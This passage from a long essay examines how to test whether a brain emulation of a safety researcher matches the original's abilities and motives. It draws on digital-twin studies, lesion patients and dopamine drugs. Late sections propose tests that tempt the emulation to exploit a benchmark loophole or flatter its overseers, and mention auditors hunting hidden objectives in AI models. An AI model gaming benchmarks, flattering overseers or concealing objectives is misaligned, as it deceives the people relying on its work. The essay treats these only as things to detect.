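Other tests cover planning, ignoring distractions and noticing that the rules of a game have changed. Some test several abilities at once, for example by having the emulation add up numbers while listening to new ones. An emulation that passes the tests of single abilities but fails the combined tests may have faulty timing between brain areas. If its scores fall by a similar amount on every test, the team should suspect a general cause, such as time steps that are too long.

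Most of these tests take minutes, but the brain also has processes that last for hours. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes how people come to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Researchers traced this to chemical changes inside neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and fade over the next three to eight hours. Byrnes suspects that something similar makes a concept easier to use if you were thinking about it three hours ago than if you last thought about it yesterday.

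An easy way to test this is to have the original and the emulation each read about an unfamiliar idea at nine, then at noon give them a problem that needs it. On other occasions, the problem comes a day later. If the original does better after the shorter gap but the emulation does not, the model probably lacks some of these slower processes, and the emulation may struggle to build in the afternoon on work it did that morning.

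A mismatch often has several possible causes. Byrnes argues that modellers who don't understand how a brain works will have little idea how to fix a model that behaves wrongly. Modellers could adjust one thing at a time in copies of the emulation and see which change removes the error. They would then need a new test to confirm the repair.

### Expertise

Linssen and Koene also recommend aptitude tests in the person's own field. For a safety researcher, these might include predicting an experiment's result from its design or working out why a training run failed. If the emulation can explain every technical term but no longer notices when a graph looks suspicious, it has lost some of the researcher's skill despite keeping her factual knowledge. In that case, the team should first check the brain structures that support skills, such as the basal ganglia, since these partly differ from the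 ones that support factual memory.

The emulation should also be ignorant of the same things as the original. She could list important papers that she has never read and methods that she has never understood. If the emulation can explain them straight after the scan, it has knowledge that didn't come from her brain, probably from gap-filling. Language models that imitate particular people already show knowledge that those people don't have.

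### What "digital twins" show about matching one person

A digital twin here is a language model given information about a real person and told to answer as that person would. It is a simulation, so its failures don't show that an emulation would fail in the same way. But researchers who study digital twins have had to work out how to measure how closely a model matches one individual, and some of the obvious measures are misleading.

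For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model, playing each person, then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its answers matched the person's 68.85% of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85.

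Twins given only someone's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the 0.85 was available without an interview. The 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that a twin is an 85% accurate copy of a person.

The score also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose someone answers 100 questions twice and gives the same answer to 81 of them. A twin that matches 69 of her first answers has a normalised accuracy of 69/81, or 0.85. It could have missed between 12 and 31 of her 81 steady answers, depending on how many of the other 19 it matched. A team testing an emulation should score the steady answers separately, because they probably include the convictions that matter most.

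A group at Columbia University found much weaker results on new questions. Its digital twins used a dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which over 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

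| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

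Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of twins are off by one point on average, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. The 500 answers therefore helped the twins tell people apart, though a correlation of 0.197 is still weak. Changing the underlying language model or its settings raised it to 0.232 at best.

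Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Some answers are popular with nearly everyone, so even a generic twin can score well on that measure. A fairer test would compare the emulation's answers with those of the original person and a thousand other people. If its answers aren't clearly closer to the original person's than to those of people of similar age and background, it hasn't captured much that is particular to that person.

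Later results on attitudes are better. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it both interviews and survey answers. In a sample of 200 people, the twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic twin, which had no personal information, 64% of the time. The people agreed with themselves 80% of the time. Twins with only demographic information still resembled the generic twin more than the person.

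The extra information didn't help these twins predict behaviour. In five games that involved sharing or risking real money, none of them predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice would have. They also tended to choose whatever earned the most. People relying on an emulated safety researcher would most need to know what she does when honesty or generosity would leave her worse off, and her description of her values may reveal little about that.

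Matching a group is easier still. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model built without interviews or anyone's individual records, so it isn't a copy of any particular person. On opinion surveys, about 6 in 100 people in a group would typically have to change their answers for the real results to match the model's.

A team could make its tests harder by building a digital twin from the original's reference record and looking for questions that she always answers the same way but the twin gets wrong. Her answers to these questions evidently aren't easy to predict from her demographics and survey answers. If the emulation answers them correctly, and its builders never saw her answers, the information probably came from her brain.

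### Why a higher score can be a worse match

The Columbia twins often answered factual questions perfectly when the real people didn't. That is an error in a copy, as it would be if the dyslexic researcher's emulation read with ease.

An emulation can also agree with the original too often. Suppose she says yes to a certain question on 80% of days and no on the other 20%. If she answers on two separate days, her answers agree with this probability:

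0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A twin that always says yes will agree with her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. It predicts her answers better than she does because it lacks her indecision. A faithful emulation should score about 1 and should hesitate over the same questions she does.

### Research tasks

Someone can have an excellent memory and still choose bad experiments, so the tests have to include research itself. Testers could ask the emulation to solve problems that the original person solved without publishing the solutions or showing them to anyone. The builders couldn't have trained any part of the model on those solutions.

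The emulation should remember problems the original has already solved, so redoing last year's proof mostly tests memory. That is still useful, because the emulation should also remember which approaches failed and why the original abandoned them. To test discovery, an outside group could prepare 40 new problems of similar difficulty, give a random 20 to the original before the scan, and keep the other 20 for the emulation. But if both can solve about half of such problems, chance alone could produce a gap of 30 percentage points, so the team would need far more problems to detect a modest loss of ability.

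Reviewing papers with planted errors gives more data per hour. The outside group plants errors in sound papers, and these errors might include an unfair comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The original reviews a random half of the papers and the emulation reviews the rest. The team has to count false alarms as well as the errors each reviewer catches, since a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to everything.

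Here is an example with invented numbers. The original catches 70% of the planted errors and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound passages. Her emulation catches 84% and wrongly objects to 21%. To separate the ability to recognise errors from the readiness to object, psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound passages flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the original, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80. For the emulation, it is 0.99 − (−0.81), which is also 1.80. The emulation is no better at recognising errors than she was, but it objects more readily, which suggests a change in caution or motivation.

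The longest test is a complete project, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a good model for one. It gave language models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data for training a model. The participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and last up to 120 hours. *TasteVal* then compared how much computing different participants needed to reach the same result. A participant who needed 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took an expert 20 would score 2.

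This design would suit an emulation because a clumsy simulated hand wouldn't affect the score, and nobody would have to judge how good the ideas were. But the best language model's score of 2.3 against the best human attempts had a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An eight-task test with that much uncertainty couldn't show that an emulation was within, say, 20% of the original.

An emulation should also work for longer than five days. Over three weeks, the team could compare when the original and the emulation each gave up on a failing idea and how often each repeated a surprising experiment. If the emulation works well on the first day but has forgotten its own results by the second week, the learning rules are probably at fault. The 120 hours of emulated work would cost roughly $1 million to $5 million, by the estimates in the sceptical LessWrong memo.

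### The limits of grading research judgement

Much of a researcher's value lies in choosing what to work on. To test this, the original could privately rank a few hundred research proposals long enough before the scan to forget most of her rankings, and the emulation could later rank the same proposals. The original should also rank some of them again after a similar delay to show how consistent she is.

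Comparing the emulation with other experts wouldn't work as well, because experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals for safety experiments. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% when pairs of researchers discussed their scores and Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident about.

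Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. The best language model they tested agreed on 60%.

The 77% is a rough figure. It comes from 85 of the pairs, so chance alone could shift it by about nine points either way. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

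More time would probably help with some disagreements, since in 17% of them somebody had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Experts may keep disagreeing about those however long they spend, so there is no reliable answer key for research judgement.

An emulation that agrees with the expert answers 77% of the time has done about as well as another expert would, but that doesn't show that it judges like the original researcher. Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which experts broadly agreed. Her own judgement would show more clearly on pairs that divide experts, so a fidelity test should use those, as long as she ranks them consistently. *TASTE* doesn't measure how often a researcher agrees with her own rankings months later, so nobody can yet say how many pairs such a test would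 need.

### Could an emulation do research without learning?

A frozen emulation would have serious trouble with a three-week project, because its notes would be its only record of the first week. People disagree about how much useful work it could still do.

A commenter on the 2023 dialogue suggested a thought experiment about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If you scanned a gold medallist just before the exam and ran the emulation without learning rules, would it do as well as the student? The commenter guessed that it would, partly because a medallist had once described solving problems by concentrating hard until the answer suddenly appeared.

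Byrnes had no strong opinion about the exam, but thought that passing it would be weak evidence of research ability. The student did most of the learning during months of practice before the scan, which would preserve the results. A researcher has to keep learning, because each new idea builds on the last. Byrnes gave the example of a frozen emulation of the physicist Edward Witten, which would know a great deal of string theory but couldn't write groundbreaking papers if it couldn't develop its understanding further.

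Another commenter thought every known method would probably produce emulations that can't learn. They thought such emulations might still be enough if people can divide hard problems into pieces so small that nobody has to remember the other pieces, but they were very unsure. They also doubted that even emulations with working learning rules would save the world, and had stopped pursuing emulation partly for that reason.

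In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post from March 2026, Byrnes argued against relying on notes as a substitute for memory. A woman who has never studied linear algebra, for example, might have a textbook that explains each unfamiliar term using other unfamiliar terms. After a few weeks of study it starts to make sense, because her brain has changed. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to understand them then, and a frozen emulation never would, because it cannot change in that way.

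Byrnes was writing about language models, which also don't change while they work. One opponent replied that a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and that plenty of useful AI research needs few new concepts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out a similar argument that good enough notes might replace lasting learning, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

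Language models have strengthened this argument since 2023, when GPT-4 couldn't solve olympiad problems. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's study outperformed human experts over days of experiments. Baig and colleagues also cite an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so a system can evidently produce original results without permanently changing.

A frozen emulation might not be able to do the same. A language model can take in hundreds of pages of notes at once, and its developers train it to use them. A person can keep only a few things in mind and has to reread the rest, so a frozen emulation would share a language model's main weakness without the ability that makes up for it.

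A team could measure how much this matters by giving the emulation the same exam twice from one saved state, first with its learning rules on and then with them off. It could also give the emulation a textbook on a subject the original had never studied, allow two weeks, and then set problems that the book doesn't answer. The original would have done the same with a different subject before the scan. If the emulation matches her on the exam but can't solve the textbook problems, it will be useful mainly for questions that her existing knowledge covers.

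## Detecting subtle changes in motivation

An emulation could pass all of these tests and still not want what the original wanted. Certain brain injuries can greatly change a person's motivation while barely affecting their abilities, and standard tests easily miss the change.

### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had been careful and responsible at work and at home. When he was 35, an operation to remove a brain tumour damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. This region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, seems to help people weigh how much each option matters to them.

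Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that EVR became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job. He ignored warnings from family and friends, put all his savings into a building business with a man his old company had fired, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, a second relationship soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. According to *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), even choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would compare the menus and seating plans, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

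Yet EVR scored at or above normal on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. He did so well that people thought he was faking his illness. His behaviour stayed the same for eight years.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how sensible people behave by giving him made-up social problems and moral dilemmas. He had to think of possible responses, predict their consequences and reason about what was right. He did at least as well as healthy people, so he still knew what a sensible person would do, but the knowledge didn't guide his own life. An emulation with the same fault could write an excellent essay on research integrity and still fail to follow those principles in its own research.

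Other patients may lose some of the knowledge as well. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* tested 20 people with damage to this region and found that they had trouble reading emotions from nonverbal cues. So a good test of social knowledge might catch some of these faults, but EVR's case shows that we can't rely on it to catch them all.

Damasio proposed that the prospect of a bad outcome normally sets off a reaction in the body, such as sweating, which the brain uses as a warning, and that EVR no longer got this warning. If so, an emulation could develop a similar problem even with perfectly copied frontal lobes, because its builders also have to simulate a body. They might leave out a stress hormone, or make the heart respond too weakly to it. Other researchers think the damaged region calculates how valuable each option is. On that view, the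 equivalent error would be a reward signal scaled too low, which would make everything at stake seem smaller than it is.

### Gambling on dopamine drugs

EVR lost a large part of his brain, but most errors in an emulation would probably be milder and more spread out. Drugs are a closer comparison because they change the brain's chemistry and leave its wiring in place.

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a neuromodulator involved in movement and reward. Doctors often treat the disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively.

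Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, in a study published in 2010, interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. MDedge, a medical news site, reported these rates when they first presented the results:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
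| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

The study compared different patients at a single point in time, so those taking the drugs may have been more prone to these problems anyway. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* also notes that a drug manufacturer supported the study. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, at 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without.

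Better evidence that the drugs cause these disorders comes from Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues, who followed 411 patients for years. According to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*, the disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. About 45% of the patients had one at some point over five years. Neuroscience News (2018) reports that the same study found 119 new cases per 1,000 person-years among people who had ever taken an agonist, and 26 among those who never had.

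An error in an emulation could have a similar effect. Compared with levodopa, an older Parkinson's drug, the common agonists favour one type of dopamine receptor, D3, over its close relative D2. D3 receptors are concentrated in a part of the brain that handles reward. If the builders set the density of D3 receptors too high, the emulation would have much the same imbalance. They could easily make this mistake if they had to estimate the density from other people's brains.

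Most patients on these drugs don't have an impulse control disorder at any given time, and those who do may have been more vulnerable to begin with. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found that affected patients were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before their illness. The same receptor error might therefore barely change one researcher but ruin another's judgement, so finding it harmless in one person's emulation wouldn't show that it was harmless in everyone's. The problems also often take more than a year to appear, so a good result in an emulation's first week is only limited evidence that it is safe.

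### Why a small change is hard to see

A researcher with a slightly weaker dread of being wrong would behave normally most of the time. Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Rechecking a result costs the original one unit of effort, and publishing a wrong result would feel as bad to her as 30 units. She rechecks when

chance of error × 30 > 1

which means whenever the chance of error is above 3.3%. In her emulation, a mis-scaled signal has cut the 30 to 18, so it rechecks only when the chance is above 5.6%.

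The original and the emulation behave differently only when the chance of error is between 3.3% and 5.6%. Both recheck results that are more likely than that to be wrong, and neither rechecks results that are less likely to be. If one result in ten falls in this range, the emulation will make the same decision as the original 90% of the time. A test made up of glaring errors would find no difference. The battery therefore needs many borderline cases, and the team has to find the original's threshold for rechecking before the scan.

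### Asking the emulation, and asking people who knew her

The simplest way to look for a change in someone's motives is to ask them, which takes almost no effort. An emulation can remember how nervous the original used to be before publishing, and may well notice if that feeling has gone.

But a person's motives can change without their noticing. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the typical effects of damage to the region that EVR lost. In PsyPost's *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect*, the Oxford neurologist Sanjay Manohar describes patients who are completely unaware of their frontal damage, even though friends and family have noticed subtle changes. Parkinson's patients with impulse disorders may be too embarrassed to mention them, and their reports often differ from their relatives'.

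Someone can even describe their feelings correctly and still give the wrong impression. Damasio and Antoine Bechara proposed that the region EVR lost is needed for emotional reactions to things that might happen, but not to things that have just happened. An emulation with this fault would feel terrible when somebody found a mistake in its work, so it could honestly say that it hates being wrong. But it would feel this only after the mistake was found, too late to prompt it to check its work.

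People who know the original may do better. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) surveyed relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, a movement disorder called ALS, and frontotemporal dementia, which often changes personality. They asked how much the patient had changed and whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral traits had the most effect on whether the patient seemed like the same person, while memory loss had little. So families seem to care about the kind of change that matters here, but the survey measured how they felt about changes they had already noticed in someone with a known illness. It doesn't show that they could spot a slightly weaker dread of being wrong.

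Relatives can also notice a change and misunderstand it. UCHealth's *When a brain tumor changes who you are* describes a woman named Edwards who stopped skiing and lost her ambition without realising it. Her friends and family noticed, but attributed the change to her divorce and the strain of raising a young child.

For an emulated researcher, close colleagues would probably be more useful than family. Before the scan, they could answer specific questions about her, such as how often she reran an experiment that had worked the first time. After working with the emulation for a month, they could answer the same questions about it. They will be looking for changes, though, and may find some that aren't there. One way to reduce this bias is to give them unsigned reviews of papers, some by the original and some by the emulation, and ask them to rate how careful each one is. The original's reviews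 would have to be ones they hadn't seen.

### Laboratory tasks

Psychologists developed the Iowa gambling task because patients like EVR did so well on ordinary tests. The player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks have large wins but larger losses, so they lose money overall. The other two have smaller wins but make money overall. The totals are too hard to track consciously, but healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and their skin begins to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this sweating.

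According to Schneider and Koenigs, follow-up studies have found that the patients' poor performance is stable over time. This is encouraging, but a stable difference between damaged and healthy brains doesn't show that the task can detect a small change in one person. A healthy player who has worked out which decks are good can't retake the test as a beginner, and an emulation will remember the original's games. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can cause them by weakening general planning and attention. *Economic and social values in the brain* also points out that the task mixes several kinds of learning. Even Parkinson's patients with impulse disorders have had mixed results on it.

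Other tasks can miss damage. In *Social and emotional functions in three patients with medial frontal lobe damage*, Baird, Dewar and colleagues found that their patients performed as well as healthy people on tests of motivational decision-making.

A cleaner design separates what someone wants from how well they can do the task. Henri-Bhargava et al. (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, showed people 12 fruits, two at a time in all 66 pairings, and asked which they preferred. They did the same with vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. Comparing every pair exposes inconsistencies, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. Three more tasks used the same format but asked about what people saw instead of what they liked. The 15 patients with ventromedial damage were less consistent in their preferences than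 other people, but no slower.

If an emulation did badly only on the preference questions, problems with its vision or attention would probably not be the cause. But the effect in patients is small, and *Economic and social values in the brain* describes evidence that their preferences mostly vary more from one occasion to the next. So here too the test has to compare the spread as well as the average.

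The team could also measure eye movements. People move their eyes faster towards a target for a larger reward. Ventromedial damage weakens this effect, and damage to deeper reward areas abolishes it. The original could do hundreds of trials in an afternoon, and hardly anyone knows how fast their own eyes move. If the emulation's eyes sped up half as much for the same reward, the team would have good reason to check how the model scales reward.

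None of these tasks is much like research. Schneider and Koenigs describe one that comes closer, the multiple errands test, in which people complete a list of errands in a real shopping centre while following certain rules. Patients with frontal damage were inefficient and broke the rules. They may do worse on this test than on most others because nobody tells them what to do next, and researchers usually have to work without that guidance too.

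### Real costs and old decisions

Saying that you would give up an evening to check a colleague's data is easier than doing it. The digital twins in the last section matched people's attitudes fairly well but couldn't predict what those people did with real money, so a good test of motives should require the subject to give something up.

Economists use games to study motivation. In the public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. Everyone does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. A team could compare how much the original and the emulation put in.

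Money may mean little to an emulation that can't spend it on things like food, though, so free time is probably a better reward to test with. The original and the emulation could each choose between an hour off and an hour spent rechecking someone else's result. The comparison is imperfect because an hour off is worth less to an emulation that has nobody to spend it with.

The original's past decisions are better evidence in one respect, because she made them without thinking of them as a test. The team would collect several hundred of these decisions, such as whether to rerun a surprising result or hold a paper back for another month, and hide them from the builders. The team would then give the emulation the information she had at the time and ask it to decide. The people who compare the answers shouldn't know which came from the original.

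As with the ranked research proposals, the most useful cases are ones she has since forgotten, and she should decide some of them again before the scan. The team could also change a detail, such as by making the suspicious result slightly less suspicious. It would help to have a close colleague predict her decisions too, because if the colleague does as well as the emulation, the cases were too easy.

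### Changes that would matter in research

Four kinds of motivational distortion seem especially dangerous in a safety researcher. Each needs its own test, which should compare what the emulation does with what the original did.

An emulation that doubts less than the original will settle for weaker evidence. To test for this, the team could ask the emulation whether some training method works and let it run as many experiments as it likes before answering. Each experiment would take an hour of its free time. Suppose the original ran nine experiments on average and the emulation runs six. If the emulation interprets a fixed set of results as well as the original did, it hasn't lost skill, and it probably needs less evidence to feel sure.

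Carelessness in checking is best measured when the emulation isn't expecting a test, because almost anyone checks more carefully when they know someone is counting. The team could slip borderline results into several weeks of normal work, including some when a deadline is close, and record which ones the emulation rechecks. The original would have to take the same test before the scan. She would agree in advance that some of her work would be a test, but wouldn't know which.

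A stronger wish to please would make an emulation go easy on people with power over it. To test for this, the team could start two copies from the same saved state and give them the same flawed proposal to review, telling one that it came from the head of the project and the other that it came from a stranger. If their reviews differ consistently over many proposals, the difference must come from who they thought wrote them. The original person can't read the same proposal for the first time twice, so she would have to review different proposals with names assigned at random, which gives a rougher measure. The team would then check whether the emulation's favoritism differs from hers, since she may also have been a bit too kind to her boss.

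The hardest change to spot may be a weaker concern for the project's purpose. The emulation would still enjoy solving problems but care less whether the solutions made anyone safer. A good test would make these two motives conflict. The team could ask the emulation to fix a fault in an AI model and measure success with a benchmark that has a loophole, so that the easiest way to raise the score leaves the fault in place. If the original person used to point out such loopholes unprompted, even when it made her own results look worse, her emulation should too. Another test would let the emulation discover that its favourite project was useless and measure how long it took to tell anyone.

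At the other extreme, an emulation that doubts everything will never finish a project, and one that has stopped caring what its colleagues think may be impossible to work with.

### Testing the battery with known faults

If an emulation passes all these tests, its motives may be intact, or the tests may be too weak to detect a change. Laboratories address this problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. If the test comes back negative on that sample, its other negative results are unreliable.

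For an emulation, this would mean deliberately making a small change to a test model and checking whether the battery catches it. Linssen and Koene point out that software makes such changes easy, since operators could replace every neuron of one type with a different version. The testers shouldn't know which copies have been altered. (AI auditors do something similar when they look for a hidden objective that colleagues have trained into a model.)

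In this invented example, a team weakens one type of dopamine receptor by different amounts and gives the testers 40 copies at each level.

| Reduction in receptor strength | Copies flagged as altered, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 38 |

The battery detects nearly all of the 20% changes and about half of the 10% changes. It flags the 5% changes hardly more often than it flags unaltered copies, so passing it is almost no evidence against an error of that size. If a 5% reduction in motivation makes the emulation let through more flawed results than the equivalence margin allows, the team needs a better battery.

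The number of controls also matters. Even if the testers had caught all 20 altered copies, the battery could still miss up to about 14% of such changes (at 95% confidence). Positive controls also cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

The ethical objection is that the experiment would deliberately interfere with the motives of an emulation that might be a person in every way that matters. Linssen and Koene note that nobody agrees on the moral status of an emulation. They worry that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could give people mental disorders that don't exist in nature. They also want clear rules on who is liable for defects, which this experiment would introduce by design.

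The original person could agree to the alteration before the scan, but it's not obvious that she can consent on behalf of a copy that will have its own experiences. The altered copy's consent wouldn't settle the matter either. Like EVR, it might see nothing wrong with itself, and it might not want to be changed back. After the test, the team would have to delete the copy, leave it altered or edit it again, and someone who thinks it is a person could object to any of these.

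On the other hand, trusting an emulation with dangerous work after an unproven test puts other people at risk. A 5% change for an afternoon may also be no worse than a glass of wine. That argument is fairly persuasive for small, brief changes, but much less so for changes like EVR's.

A team could avoid some of the problem by trying the battery on living people first. Parkinson's patients who are about to start an agonist could take it before their first dose and every few months afterwards. If their scores changed before they or their families noticed a problem, that would be strong evidence that the battery works, and nobody would have taken a drug they didn't need. The original could also take the tests after a beta blocker, which dampens the effect of adrenaline on the heart, on some days and after a placebo on others. If her scores don't differ between the two, the battery probably can't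 detect a slightly faulty stress response in her emulation. These experiments can't imitate every modelling error, but they would reduce the number of altered copies the team had to make.

### When being an emulation is the cause

Even a perfect copy might want different things once it learned it was an emulation, as Linssen and Koene expect. The original may have dreaded mistakes partly because she could lose her job and her friends' respect over them. Her emulation has no rent to pay, and her friends may not think of it as her. It also depends on its operators for everything, so it has good reason to please them. If it checks its work less and flatters people more, the cause could be a copying error or an accurate copy's reaction to its new circumstances. The family of the woman with the brain tumour had a similar problem explaining her behaviour and guessed wrong.

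It would help to test the emulation before it knows what it is, but a woman who remembers lying down for a fatal scan will know as soon as she wakes up. A team could avoid this with placebo uploads. The original would go under anaesthetic, say, six times and wake each time to the same headset and simulated room. The scan would follow one of the six, chosen at random without telling her. Each time she woke, she would take the same tests, knowing she might now be the emulation. Her results on the placebo days would show how she behaves under that uncertainty, so a difference between them and the emulation's first results would point to a copying error.

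The procedure is grim and might not work, because hunger or an itch under the headset could reveal the answer. It also doesn't test how she would change after six months as software.

For those later changes, the team could compare edited and placebo versions of the emulation. Suppose the emulation now rechecks fewer borderline results than the original did, and the team suspects that its dopamine receptors are too weak. The team starts many copies from one saved state and tells them all that they may have received a correction. Half get stronger receptors, and the other half get a placebo edit that changes nothing. Both groups know they are emulations and think they may have been edited, so any consistent difference between them comes from the receptors.

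If the edited copies go back to checking as often as the original did, the receptors may have been the problem. But the edit could also be hiding a reaction to the new circumstances, just as a stimulant can hide the effects of a bad night's sleep. To tell these apart, the team should measure something that losing a job and a social life probably wouldn't affect much, such as how much faster the emulation's eyes move for a larger reward. If this differed from the original before the edit and matches it afterwards, a copying error is the more likely explanation. If it matched before the edit but no longer does, the team has probably damaged a good copy.

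The two causes need different remedies. A receptor error has to be corrected in the model. If the emulation has stopped checking its work because it no longer has a reputation to lose, putting its name on its papers and letting other researchers criticise them might be enough.

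## Slow divergence as the emulation learns

An emulation can match the original researcher on its first day and still become a different researcher within a year. If she had lived, her brain would have kept changing with everything she read and did. The emulation also changes with experience, using the learning rules its builders supplied. If those rules are slightly wrong, each day will change it a little differently from how the same day would have changed her. This gradual divergence is called drift. Tests in the first week can't measure it because most of it hasn't happened yet.

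### Why slow changes are hard to measure

A brain changes on several timescales at once.

| Change | Timescale | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires | Milliseconds | Direct recordings, with well-tested equations |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or tires | Under a second to minutes | Repeated stimulation of the same cells |
| A synapse changes strength lastingly | Takes minutes to hours, and can last a lifetime | Mostly standard stimulation in the laboratory |
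| Synapses grow and disappear | Days to weeks | Repeated imaging of small samples in living animals |

A probe can record thousands of spikes in a minute, so modellers have plenty of data on firing. To learn a rule for how synapses change over a week, they would have to measure a synapse, track the activity of both its neurons all week, and then measure it again. But a detailed scan needs dead tissue, so it captures each sample at only one point in time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that recordings from living brains usually last only minutes to hours. Neurons in a dish are easier to follow, and existing equations reproduce how their synapses respond to laboratory stimulation. But according to the sceptical LessWrong memo, nobody knows whether those equations hold for the natural activity of a working brain.

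Synaptic changes on different timescales also affect one another. Deperrois and Graupner (2020), in *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity*, note that researchers have studied brief and lasting changes extensively but know little about how they interact. A modeller could get both roughly right separately and still get their combined effect wrong.

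Researchers can now follow some slow changes in living animals. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. After the mice learned to fear a signal, the synapses on the neurons' branches reorganized, while those at the start of the output fibre became more stable. Modellers want this kind of data, but this study covers only one class of synapse on one type of neuron.

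Even a single neuron may follow more than one rule for changing its synapses. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) studied common excitatory neurons in the cortex of living animals. Synapses on a neuron's upper branches tended to strengthen if their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on the lower branches tended to strengthen if the neuron itself fired at the same time. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced strengthening on the lower branches but not on the upper ones. A model that applied one rule to the whole neuron would therefore be wrong about some of its synapses.

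The same study came up in a journal club for the Memory Decoding Challenge. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) describes the challenge as an attempt to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Success would show that a scan contains what someone has learned, but not how that person would learn something new.

The memo suggests finding the rules by brute force. A laboratory would grow neurons, stimulate them in a known way, kill them at a set time and measure what had changed. Each neuron provides only one "after" measurement, so the laboratory would need a great many neurons. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which of these quantities is closer to the number required.

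### No learning, and slightly wrong learning

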